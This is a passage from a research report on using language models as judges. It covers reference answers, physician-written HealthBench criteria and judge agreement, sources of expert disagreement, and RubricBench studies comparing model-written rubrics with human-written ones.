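In *No Free Labels*, the main references for the finance questions came from human experts. In the experiment with 11 judges, they came from GPT-4o. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used both human and model references in *RAVEL*. They collected professional writing, including fiction, reports and contracts, and wrote instructions that could have produced each text. They had three models respond to the instructions and compared the responses blind with the human text. In 10.5% of cases, a model's version won and became the reference. A professional's text is therefore a good starting point for a reference, but not always the best one.

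For questions with a right answer, a reference answer's correctness seems to matter more than who wrote it. GPT-4 wrote the original references for the maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 were wrong or inconsistent. Because of a sign error, one reference gave the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0 instead of 3, so a judge that followed it would mark every correct answer wrong.

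To measure the damage, Krumdick and colleagues made wrong references by editing the human-written ones so that they kept their style but reached a different conclusion. They compared these with other kinds of reference on questions that GPT-4o could answer correctly:

| Reference | Kappa with the analysts |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, checked by people | 0.61 |
| From an unrelated question | 0.50 |
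| None | 0.46 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 |

An unrelated reference did no measurable harm, which suggests the judges could identify it as useless. The wrong references were plausible enough that the judges followed them and rejected many correct answers. Occasionally a judge detected the mistake and overruled the reference, but not often enough to keep these errors from affecting the result.

The difference between human-written references and checked GPT-4o ones was not statistically significant, and Krumdick and colleagues conclude that checking a model's answer may be enough. That seems reasonable as a way to save work, but the result doesn't show that the two kinds of reference are equally good. The human-written references were still 0.08 ahead, with a margin of error of 0.06 to 0.07 on each value. The comparison also covers only questions that GPT-4o answered correctly. For the rest,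 an expert would have had to correct GPT-4o's answer or write a new one, and a judge similar to GPT-4o probably needs the most help on those questions.

If a judge writes its own reference and gets the question wrong, its mistake becomes the standard. In the pairwise comparison, all five judges had lower agreement on questions they got wrong when they used their own reference than when they used none. For GPT-4o, kappa fell from 0.28 to 0.14. Each of these differences is small compared with its margin of error, and in single grading four of the five judges did slightly better with their own reference. At best, the improvement was much smaller than the one from a human-written reference. Judges using their own reference or none were also more likely to approve their own wrong answers than those of other models. Human-written references reduced that bias.

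A reference from a weaker model than the judge can still help a little. When Shi, Liu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B references from Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, Llama's average accuracy on four datasets rose from 83.2% without a reference to 85.0%. With references from the still weaker Tulu 2 7B, accuracy was 83.4%, practically the same as with none.

Human corrections to model-written references can help strong judges. Shi, Liu and colleagues took 23 pairs from LLMBar-Adversarial that GPT-4o had misjudged even with its own reference. One of the researchers corrected the references without seeing the answers or the human verdicts. The table below gives accuracy on the whole dataset, with the share of the gap to the 95% human ceiling in brackets.

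| Judge | No reference | GPT-4o's reference | With human corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 86.8% (15%) | 88.4% (31%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 86.7% (14%) | 88.6% (34%) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 71.0% | 79.9% (37%) | 81.8% (45%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.3% | 82.8% (17%) | 84.6% (29%) |

For the two GPT models, correcting 23 of the 319 references roughly doubled the share recovered. GPT-4o's result is biased upward because the researchers chose pairs it had got wrong, so new verdicts on them could hardly lower its score. The other three judges are a better test, since their errors didn't determine the selection. They also gained nearly two points each, but that is only about six pairs out of 319, and the selection may have favoured them too because models often make the same mistakes. Still, this suggests that an expert's time is better spent finding and correcting the wrong references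 than rewriting them all.

### Valid answers that differ from the reference

A reference shows only one good answer, so a judge that compares everything with it may mark down another answer that an expert would accept. RefEval explicitly tells the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. This instruction is sensible when the user wanted a short reply. But if a doctor's reference omits a useful warning and a model's answer includes it, the instruction counts against the better answer.

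The results so far provide little evidence about how often a reference answer leads a judge to penalise a valid alternative. Krumdick and colleagues designed their finance questions to have one unambiguous answer, and took only maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench because its other categories allow many acceptable answers. Their analysts could also see the reference while grading. Even on more open questions, that design could miss the problem, because analysts and judge might both penalise the same valid alternative and appear to agree. A proper test would need experts who grade without seeing the reference, and enough good answers that differ from it.

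In writing tasks, almost any good answer will differ from the reference answer. For the English tasks in *RAVEL* that ask for a complete text written from scratch, the reference is on average about 24 times as long as the instruction. Most of the reference, including its examples, order and wording, is therefore its writer's choice rather than something the instruction required.

Some indirect evidence suggests that references help less with open-ended work. Shi, Liu and colleagues also used the judges' verdicts to train two models, with and without references. References clearly improved the trained models' coding and maths. On creative tasks, references still helped one model considerably but helped the second less. The researchers suggest that the second model, which had less prior training, was worse at using a reference when many answers are possible.

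In law, two competent readers can reach different conclusions from the same text. Nagl's survey of legal grading describes a study of Thai bar exam answers in which no judge reproduced a defensible minority reading. A reference that follows the majority reading could cause this if it doesn't mention that another conclusion is defensible. But a judge without a reference might also prefer the majority reading, because it appears more often in the model's training data. To find out how much the reference contributes, researchers would need to have the same judges grade answers that defend the minority reading, with and without the reference.

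A Polish exam shows why the two causes call for different remedies. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which rules on public procurement disputes, and a model judge's grades differed substantially from the examining committee's. The models taking the exam scored only 70 to 74 points on its multiple-choice knowledge test, where the committee expected more than 90%, so a lack of legal knowledge is one plausible explanation for the judge's poor grading too. A reference could supply some of that knowledge, but it would help less if the judge and the committee disagreed about how to interpret the law or how much credit an argument deserves. The correctors of the German mock exam disagreed widely even though they had the model solution.

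Taking a majority vote among more judges is unlikely to correct for a reference that omits a valid answer. In the experiment by Shi, Liu and colleagues, references raised agreement among the 11 judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. That is welcome when the reference is right and complete, but when it leaves out a valid answer, the judges are more likely to reject that answer together.

One reply to the objection is to provide several references. Shi, Liu and colleagues had a judge make a separate comparison with each reference and then took a majority vote. Average accuracy rose from 81.4% with one reference to 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five, so most of the small gain came from adding the second and third references. Voting also doesn't solve the problem of minority readings. If two references follow the majority reading and one follows the minority reading, an answer that follows the minority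 reading will probably lose two votes to one.

It would make more sense to accept an answer that matches *any* of the references. Shi, Liu and colleagues also tested a version of this by putting three references in one prompt and asking the judge to find the best match to any of them. Across four datasets, the judges scored 74.8%, compared with 77.0% for RefMatch with a single reference. The longer prompt may have confused them, or they may have matched superficial features. The result is discouraging, but it doesn't test the objection, because the references came from models responding to the same instruction and nobody had selected them to represent different defensible answers. If an expert wrote one reference for each accepted reading, the extra references would contain new information.

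Another option is to instruct the judge to treat the reference as only one acceptable answer and give credit for sound alternatives. This is easy to do and probably better than telling it to penalise anything outside the reference. But the judge must then assess the alternatives without the reference's help, which is the problem it had at the start. A judge that is weak on Thai law won't be able to identify defensible minority readings just because the prompt allows for them.

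An expert can solve this by naming the acceptable alternatives in advance and marking which parts of the reference are essential. In the lease question, for example, the $7,875 expense and the $4,875 still to be recorded are essential, but the order of the steps isn't. In a legal question, the expert could list the two readings a court might accept and what an answer must say to defend each. The reference is then close to a rubric, which sets a looser standard than a full answer because it states what a good answer must contain without prescribing the rest.

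## How well do model judges apply criteria that physicians wrote?

A model judge can misapply the criteria even when the rubric is good. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, lets researchers check how often this happens, because physicians also gave verdicts on many of the criteria that the judge applies.

### 60,896 verdicts from physicians

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations in which someone asks a model about health. According to Inspect Evals, 262 physicians from 60 countries worked on it, and its rubrics contain more than 48,000 criteria. The conversations fall into seven themes, including emergencies, questions that lack important details, and clinical paperwork.

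Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. In two examples from Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), *Does the Citation Matter?*, an answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the judge's standard prompt, which covers one criterion at a time. The judge must return "false" if any part of the criterion is unmet, but an answer needn't include every example in a list that begins with "such as" or "including".

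Most criteria are specific to a single conversation, but 34 recur across many. HealthBench's meta-evaluation uses only these 34, which describe behaviours that physicians broadly agreed were important. Borgohain and Mariathas report that 186 of the physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer graded on one criterion. Exactly two physicians gave a verdict in 94.1% of cases.

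The original judge, GPT-4.1, reached an overall macro F1 of 0.709 with the physicians. The physicians' macro F1 with each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across the seven themes. The judge's score is near the top of that range, but it doesn't show whether the judge did better or worse than a typical physician on any one theme.

Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026. They were auditing Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, and needed a judge because none of their coders had clinical training. On a random sample of 3,000 physician-graded examples, GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians at a macro F1 of 0.707, compared with 0.681 between physicians.

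With a sample of this size, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.02, so the judge's lead could be due to chance. The replication also reused the original physicians' verdicts, so it confirms that the calculation is reproducible, but not that a new group of physicians would agree with GPT-4.1 to the same extent.

### Two comparisons from Japan

Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to the Japanese healthcare system and tested model judges on them in two ways.

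The original meta-evaluation included physicians' verdicts for 52 of the consultations. English-language judges reached a macro F1 of 0.667 to 0.674 with those physicians, who reached 0.728 with each other. The judges were behind by about 0.06, whereas GPT-4.1 was slightly ahead in the replication.

The comparison is much smaller, with 852 physician verdicts on 412 cases, so a difference of a few hundredths isn't strong evidence. The selection of consultations is also unusual, because Hisada and colleagues kept only those in which a patient or another layperson asks the question. The result is a good reason not to claim that model judges are better than physicians at applying criteria, but it is too uncertain to show that they are worse.

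The second test used new verdicts from two Japanese physicians, who independently judged whether one model's answer to each consultation met each criterion. A group centred on physicians among the researchers settled their disagreements, producing final verdicts on 997 criteria. Nine judge configurations (some using the same model with different reasoning settings) scored a macro F1 of 0.795 to 0.851 against the final verdicts, while the two physicians scored 0.756 against each other.

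When compared with the settled verdicts, the physicians score 0.858 and 0.898, above all nine judges. Every judge appeared to outperform the physicians because the judges were compared with the settled verdicts, while each physician was compared with another individual physician.

That comparison is unfair in the other direction, because the physicians helped to produce the final verdicts. They agreed with each other 75.6% of the time. If the final verdicts keep every judgment they shared and match each physician in half of the disagreements, each physician will agree with the final verdicts about 88% of the time, regardless of skill. The realistic ceiling for a judge is therefore between 75.6% and about 88%. To find that ceiling, researchers would need a third physician who took no part in settling the verdicts.

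The Japanese scores aren't comparable with GPT-4.1's 0.709, though they look far higher, because macro F1 changes with the share of criteria marked as met. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met in HealthBench and 48% in the Japanese set.

### GPT-5 and the stricter judges

The largest disagreement between a strong model and physicians comes from Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Ren needed a judge to grade the assistant's answers and tried five models on 6,853 cases that physicians had already labelled. (The physicians' verdicts come from HealthBench-style grading, not from clinicians in Zanzibar.)

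GPT-5 marked about 58% of the criteria as met, nearly 19 percentage points less than the physicians did. The open model gpt-oss-120b was closest, at 3.8 points below the physicians. The largest open models marked more criteria as met than the physicians did.

The table shows results for cases where the physicians agreed with each other. The first three columns of figures are Ren's, and the last two are calculated from them.

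| Judge | Agreement | "Met" cases it got right | "Not met" cases it got right | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Nemotron 253B | 87.4% | 92.9% | 55.3% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.1% | 80.7% | 69.5% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
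| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 0.76 | 0.64 |

GPT-5 has the lowest macro F1 of the five models but ties for first on balanced accuracy. Llama 4 Maverick drops from second on macro F1 to last on balanced accuracy. GPT-5 therefore seems no worse at telling good answers from bad ones. It is stricter about marking a criterion as met, so it catches many more of the failures (81.9%) but also rejects many answers that the physicians accepted.

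For reproducing the scores that physicians would have given, gpt-oss-120b is the better choice, and Ren chose it partly for that reason. It is also an open model, so other researchers can repeat the grading. GPT-5's strictness may be useful to a developer who wants to find answers that omit an important warning.

### Why a newer model need not be a closer judge

A newer model usually knows more medicine, but that doesn't always settle how much an answer must say to meet a criterion. Suppose a criterion requires advice to seek urgent care if symptoms get worse, and the answer says to go to hospital if breathing becomes difficult. One physician might accept this as the same advice in practice, while another might reject it because other symptoms could also get worse.

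The HealthBench prompt tells the judge to fail an answer if any part of the criterion is missing. A capable model that follows instructions closely may apply this rule more strictly than a busy physician would. This could plausibly explain GPT-5's results, but Ren didn't test it.

The Japanese results support the same conclusion. On a scale where a perfect answer scores 1, all nine judge configurations gave scores that averaged 0.05 to 0.22 below the physicians' final scores. The strictest was GPT-6.1-Sol, a commercial model from OpenAI. Its score for a consultation differed from the physicians' final score by 0.26 on average, slightly more than the two physicians' scores differed from each other (0.235).

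Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that can run on a single graphics card, had the highest agreement, at 0.851 when it answered immediately and 0.820 to 0.825 when it reasoned first. Additional reasoning made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. Perhaps it led Qwen to mark answers down for slight shortcomings, but Hisada and colleagues don't report an experiment that tests this.

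A judge that is strict about marking criteria as met lowers scores by withholding points for merits, but raises them by overlooking the faults that negative criteria describe. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, GPT-5's agreement with physicians was 0.768 on positive criteria and 0.920 on negative ones, using Gwet's AC1, another measure that corrects for chance. If serious faults are rare, high agreement on negative criteria is easier to achieve because the judge and the physicians will both mark most of these criteria as not met. The judge could still miss many of the faults that do occur.

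A developer also cannot choose one well-calibrated judge and use it everywhere. *NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark on the care of patients with nasopharyngeal cancer, tested gpt-oss-120b, the judge closest to physicians in Ren's comparison. In a first audit of 548 verdicts, it agreed with physicians 81.4% of the time (kappa 0.61). In a broader audit of 1,013 verdicts, agreement fell to 70.5% and kappa to 0.39. It recognised only 51.8% of the criteria that physicians had marked as met, compared with 84.0% in Ren's test. GPT-4.1, an older model, agreed with physicians about 78% of the time in both audits.

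Sometimes the choice of judge model makes little difference. When the Inspect Evals developers tried three small judges on the HealthBench meta-evaluation, including GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, they found no statistically significant difference. They kept GPT-4o mini as the default even though they considered it outdated.

### What limits the score

Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of HealthBench cases, so no judge can agree with every verdict. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore suggest that GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.709 mostly reflects this disagreement rather than a weakness in the model.

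To check how much this explains, suppose a judge is right on every case where the two physicians agree, and divides its verdicts evenly between "met" and "not met" on the rest. It would match 77.5% of the verdicts plus half of the remaining 22.5%, or about 89%. With 77% of verdicts "met", its macro F1 would be about 0.84.

GPT-4.1 is well below that level, so it must also make mistakes on cases where the physicians agree. Ren's table shows the same for other judges. On those cases, the five models' agreement with the physicians ranged from 71.8% to 88.7%, and three of them agreed less often than a judge that marks every criterion as "met".

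This is consistent with the finding that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. Individual physicians also make mistakes, so matching the average physician is a modest target.

### Why physicians disagree

To find the sources of disagreement, Borgohain and Mariathas first divided the variation in all the verdicts into parts:

$$\text{verdict} = \text{average} + \text{physician effect} + \text{criterion effect} + \text{remainder}$$

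How lenient or strict each physician is in general (the physician effect) accounts for 2.4% of the variance. How easy each criterion is to meet (the criterion effect) accounts for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% is specific to the individual case.

The last figure is a remainder that also includes cases on which the physicians fully agree, so it is not the share of disagreement that depends on the case. If one answer clearly meets a criterion and another clearly doesn't, the verdicts differ between the answers even though the physicians agree on each one.

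A rough calculation separates physicians' disagreement over the same answer from real differences between answers, which physicians see alike. If two physicians disagree on 22% of cases, disagreement contributes a variance of 0.22/2 = 0.11. Of the total variance of 0.18, the remainder is 0.148. After subtracting the small physician effect, about 70% of the remainder is disagreement and about 30% is real differences.

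Borgohain and Mariathas also studied disagreement directly but could explain little of it. Differences among the 34 criteria accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. Disagreement differed little between medical specialties, and a text-analysis model given the conversation, answer and criterion predicted no better than chance whether physicians would disagree. These findings suggest that better criteria alone won't remove most disagreement, but the study compared existing criteria and didn't test rewritten ones.

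The clearest pattern concerned missing information. A separate group of physicians had labelled some conversations according to the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Kind of uncertainty | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when context was missing or wording was ambiguous as in conversations without uncertainty. When the medical evidence itself was unclear, the odds ratio was 1.01 (95% interval 0.82 to 1.25), so any effect is probably small.

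This may be because the physicians were judging an answer, not choosing a treatment. Doctors often argue about unclear evidence, but they can agree that a good answer should say the evidence is unclear. Criteria about expressing uncertainty had the lowest rate of disagreement of the seven groups, at 19.2%, which fits this explanation.

Criteria about asking for more context had the highest rate of disagreement, at 30.0%. When a question leaves out information, each physician has to fill it in. Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child but doesn't mention the child's weight. One physician may imagine a typical child and accept an answer that gives a usual dose. Another may think of a small or ill child and reject any answer that doesn't ask for more information.

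The advice for benchmark builders is to add the missing details to the conversation, unless they are testing whether a model asks for them. The benefit would probably be limited, because the kind of uncertainty explained only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

Some of the rest may arise because individual physicians are inconsistent. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so nobody can measure this. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time when they saw the same borderline sample again. Model judges seem to be more consistent, though that doesn't make them accurate. When Hisada and colleagues had their main judge grade the same answers twice on unchanged criteria, 7.3% of the verdicts changed.

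### When experts disagree on principle

If physicians disagree because of carelessness or chance, averaging more verdicts will solve the problem. But Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* that in mental health the average can hide principled differences.

Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers that four models gave to messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. After a 90-minute training session, each psychiatrist rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including likelihood of harm, empathy, and clarity about the limits of an AI model. The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist's ratings ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor.

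The psychiatrists disagreed more on answers about suicide, where safety matters most, than on answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Their differences were also consistent. On the factor about the limits of AI, one psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2, including in 163 of the 170 cases where a colleague gave a 4.

In interviews, the strict psychiatrist said an answer deserved a high rating only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues trace such differences to three clinical outlooks. One psychiatrist put avoiding harm first, another cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and the strict one emphasised the user's cultural and social situation.

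Averaging the first two psychiatrists' ratings on this factor gives about 3, a rating neither of them believes is right. A judge that reproduces the average would be following a standard that no psychiatrist holds, while one that agrees perfectly with either of the two would appear mediocre against the average, even though it applies a defensible standard consistently.

There is strong evidence that these differences are systematic, but weaker evidence about their cause. With only three psychiatrists, we can't separate clinical outlook from personal habit. They also explained their reasoning after they had finished rating, when people may give their choices a more coherent justification than they had at the time. The very low correlations are also partly technical, because there is little variation to match when one rater gives almost every answer the same score.

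HealthBench seems to show the opposite, since individual physicians' general leniency explained only 2.4% of the variance. One likely reason is that its physicians judged only whether an answer met a given criterion. If the criterion were "reminds the user that it is an AI", the strict and the lenient psychiatrist would probably agree on which answers meet it. They would still disagree about whether the criterion belongs in the rubric and how many points it deserves.

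A rubric can therefore make experts agree on the verdicts because whoever chose its criteria has already settled the question of principle. High agreement on the verdicts is then little evidence that other experts would have written the same criteria.

### What the test leaves out

The meta-evaluation covers 34 shared criteria, less than 0.1% of the criteria in HealthBench. The shared criteria describe general behaviour, while many of the others name a particular drug, dose or symptom. These specific criteria might be easier to judge, because a specific fact is either in the answer or not, or harder, because recognising the same fact in different words requires medical knowledge.

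In *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (2026), the ideal answers that come with HealthBench scored only about 47 out of 100 on the full rubrics. The paper attributes the low score to the benchmark's difficulty rather than to harsh judging, because its judges, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with physicians on 82.5% of the meta-evaluation.

But that agreement rate covers only the shared criteria, and it is not very high, since always saying "met" would score 77% on all the physicians' verdicts and 85.2% on the cases in Ren's table. The judges could still have been too strict on the thousands of criteria specific to one conversation, and the Japanese results make this plausible. Those results cover such criteria, so they are some of the best evidence on this point, but they come from only 77 consultations, and the physicians graded the answers while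 reviewing the criteria.

Testing how well a judge applies criteria also doesn't show whether the criteria are right. Hisada and colleagues found that over a third of the problems they corrected came from the original HealthBench rubrics. For a conversation about postpartum depression, one criterion deducted 10 points for recommending a change to the medication schedule without first consulting the psychiatrist. Another added 7 points for suggesting that the patient could split or skip a dose if tiredness built up. The same advice could trigger both, so a judge that applied them correctly would produce a score that makes no medical sense. The criteria conflicted because several physicians had written them and nobody had reconciled them.

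A criterion that is sensible in one country can also be wrong in another. Hisada and colleagues translated a Brazilian conversation about chest pain into Japanese and graded an answer from Claude Opus 5.5 that told the user to call 119, the Japanese ambulance number. The same judge gave the answer 0.51 with the translated rubric, which required Brazilian emergency numbers, and 0.84 with the rubric that physicians had adapted to Japan.

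One remedy for faulty criteria is to have physicians review them together. HealthBench Professional (2026), a successor to HealthBench, tests answers to clinicians' own professional questions. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that it has 525 cases, each with a physician-written rubric. Hisada and colleagues cite it as a precedent for their own meta-review, in which physicians settle disputed points after individual reviewers have finished. This kind of review can remove contradictions like the one about skipped doses, but it doesn't by itself show that a judge applies the corrected criteria well. It also can't help when an answer contains a dangerous error that none of the criteria mention.

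None of these tests shows how much the criteria helped the judge, because none had a condition without them. The tests could hardly have included one, since a judge can't decide whether a criterion is met without knowing the criterion. We therefore can't calculate the share of the gap recovered. That would take a task the judge can also do without criteria, such as choosing between two answers.

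## How much is lost when the model writes the criteria itself?

Choosing between two answers is the task in RubricBench, which Zhang and colleagues built to compare judges' own rubrics with human-written ones.

### How the pairs and the human rubrics came about

The pairs come from three existing collections in which people had already chosen the better answer. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair only if it was difficult in at least one of three ways:

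- The instruction had several requirements, some of them unstated. For example, an explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents should avoid jargon even if the user doesn't say so.
- The worse answer looked better, because it was at least 1.5 times as long, had neater formatting or sounded more confident.
- Model judges made at least two distinct reasoning errors when they evaluated the pair.

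This left 1,147 pairs. About 37% are general chat, 24% coding and 24% science and maths, and the rest test instruction following and safety.

For each instruction, two annotators independently wrote a short list of yes-or-no criteria, and a senior reviewer merged the lists, keeping only what both supported. The annotators didn't see the answers, so they couldn't write criteria that just described the winning one, which would have made the human rubrics look better than they were.

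The paper's abstract describes these rubrics as "expert-annotated", in a looser sense of "expert" than this report's. The nine annotators were practitioners familiar with the subject areas and doctoral candidates in computer science or related fields. A doctoral candidate in computer science is arguably an expert on coding questions. But the benchmark has no medical or legal category, so it shows what a careful, technically trained person adds to a model's rubric rather than what a physician or lawyer would.

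### Accuracy with each kind of rubric

The last column below, calculated from the others, gives the gain from the judge's own rubric as a share of the gain from the human one.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Share of the human rubric's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 13% |
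| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 12% |

For five of the seven judges, the rubric they wrote themselves achieved 13% or less of what the human rubric did. The gap between the two was 22 to 28 points for every judge, and it was not clearly smaller for stronger models.

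These differences are large partly because Zhang and colleagues selected pairs in which length, formatting and tone point to the wrong answer. Without a rubric, two of the judges did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, with DeepSeek right only 39% of the time. The loss on ordinary answers is probably much smaller.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B on more ordinary answers in *Support Vector Rubrics*, using three general benchmarks of answer pairs. It averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% with one it wrote itself. Replacing a judge's overall impression with an incomplete list can do harm when that impression is mostly right. A self-written rubric didn't help a newer judge, GPT-5.4, on RubricBench either (61.1% without, 60.3% with).

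A low score could still mean that the judges apply rubrics badly, rather than that the rubrics are bad. To check this, Zhang and colleagues had two people and a Gemini model judge the same 100 pairs with each kind of rubric:

| | Human rubric | Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

People did nearly as badly as the model when they used the model's criteria, so most of the loss comes from the criteria. If we take the people's 92% as the ceiling, replacing Gemini's rubric with the human one closed 29 points of the 38-point gap, or 76%. The experiment didn't test people without a rubric, so it can't show whether Gemini's rubric misled them or merely failed to help.

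### More computation does not close the difference

Zhang and colleagues tried having a model write many rubrics for the same question and having it revise one repeatedly. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with 4 sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32, while Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at around 57%. Extra rounds of revision changed Gemini's accuracy from 58.0% to 58.6% and then 58.2%, while GPT-4o mini's fell slightly each time.

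Gemini 3 Flash did score higher with more human criteria, rising from 75.4% with two criteria picked at random from the human rubric to 85.3% with eight. Even with two, it scored far above its best result using criteria it wrote itself.

We would expect this if the model's mistakes are systematic, because an unstated requirement that it does not infer will be missing from nearly every sample.

However, all the extra computation went into reconsidering the same instruction, so the experiment doesn't test a judge that first consults a textbook, a clinical guideline or other answers to the question.

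### What a self-written rubric gets wrong

In one RubricBench question, a user asks for Java code that converts any SQL query into a query for MongoDB, a database with a different query language, and handles "all the cases". This isn't realistic, and the human rubric requires the answer to say so, state which queries it supports, and provide code for those.

The model-written rubric treats "all cases" as a requirement. It also requires a particular software library and design pattern, neither of which the user mentioned, and it has no criterion for whether the task is feasible.

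One of the two answers presents a partial converter as complete. The other explains that a complete converter is impossible and offers code for a limited set of queries. This honest answer wins under the human criteria but loses under the model's for being incomplete. In writing its rubric, the model therefore left out a requirement, invented others, and gave the most weight to a complete converter, which no answer could provide.

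To find out how common such mistakes are, Zhang and colleagues compared the human rubrics with those from five automatic methods. The methods recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the model-written criteria matched no human one, which Zhang and colleagues call the "hallucination rate". That name is too harsh, because one method produced about 15 criteria per question, while most human rubrics had 4 to 6. Even if its list included all five criteria of a human rubric, two-thirds of the list would still match nothing. The matching was also strict, so a broader version of a human criterion counted as a miss.

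The share of human criteria recovered is more informative, because a missing criterion can't affect the verdict. CheckEval, the method with the highest share, starts from general criteria that people chose.

The model-written criteria were also less well matched to what users needed. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 17.9% of them at the lowest level of necessity, compared with 10.1% of the human-written ones. Stricter criteria also tended to be more necessary, but this correlation was weaker in the model-written rubrics (0.13) than in the human ones (0.31).

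The losses were largest on safety. With three kinds of self-written rubric, Gemini 3 Flash chose the right answer in only 25% to 29% of the safety pairs, compared with 89% to 91% with human rubrics. If a user asks for something harmful, a model that lists the user's requirements produces a checklist for complying, because the requirement to refuse isn't in the instruction. This category has only about 80 pairs, but a difference of 60 points is too large to be chance.

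Experts also often require things the instruction doesn't ask for. For example, a dietitian would expect a diet plan for a patient with diabetes to include a warning about their diabetes medication, even if the patient only asked for the plan.

### Learning the criteria from pairs of answers

Sun and colleagues think self-written rubrics fail because the model tries to describe a good answer. It lists qualities such as clarity and completeness, which both answers in a close pair may have. Their method asks instead what separates a better answer from a worse one, and learns this from 36,591 pairs in HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences:

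1. A model sees an instruction and two answers, learns which answer people preferred, and writes two to six specific criteria that this answer meets better than the other.
2. The researchers merge near-duplicates into a bank, which ends up with 1,024 criteria.
3. The judge applies criteria to both answers in each pair. A criterion scores +1 if only answer A meets it, −1 if only answer B does, and 0 if the verdicts are the same. The judge also says which answer is better on that criterion, which adds or subtracts 0.25.
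4. A small network learns to select relevant criteria from the words in the instruction. Each criterion also gets a fixed weight, which is the same for all instructions.
5. The researchers find the pairs that the bank still gets wrong or only barely right. For each, a model writes a new answer that looks plausible but is worse than the preferred one. These pairs supply new criteria, and rarely useful criteria leave the bank.

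Training has three rounds. The name comes from support vector machines, a classification method in which the examples closest to the boundary between two classes determine where it lies. The pairs in step 5 play that role here.

The verdict depends on the sign of

$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the score from step 3, $w_i$ is the criterion's weight, and $\alpha_i(x)$ is its relevance to instruction $x$. Suppose two criteria apply, with combined weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Only answer A meets the first, and the judge prefers A on it, so it scores 1.25. Both answers meet the second, but B does so slightly better, so it scores −0.25. Then F = 0.6 × 1.25 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.65, and A wins.

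Before the judge compares a new pair of answers, the system picks six criteria from its bank based only on the instruction. On RubricBench, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% with these criteria, 59.0% with its own rubrics, and 83.1% with human rubrics in the same setup. The gap between the selected criteria and the human rubrics is three pairs out of 1,147. The same bank also worked with four other judges, and all five averaged 80.6%.

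The weights given to the criteria seem to matter even more than how the model looks for them. Accuracy fell to 73.5% when Sun and colleagues had the model describe a good answer instead of comparing two, and to 64.3% when they gave all six selected criteria the same weight.

### Why equal accuracy is not an equal rubric

The learned criteria and the human ones led to different verdicts on 27% of the pairs. Each was right on about half of these, so their overall accuracy was nearly equal.

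In one case that was judged correctly only with the human rubric, a user asked for a self-introduction to be polished. Under the learned criteria, a neat list of suggestions ranked above the rewritten text, because the bank had no criterion for whether the answer did what the user asked. It also had none for asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request, or for checking whether an answer's figures could be derived from the user's data. The self-written rubrics had much the same omissions.

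The human rubrics also had faults. For a short, polite email, they rewarded a long reply that covered topics the user hadn't mentioned, while the learned criteria favoured a concise one.

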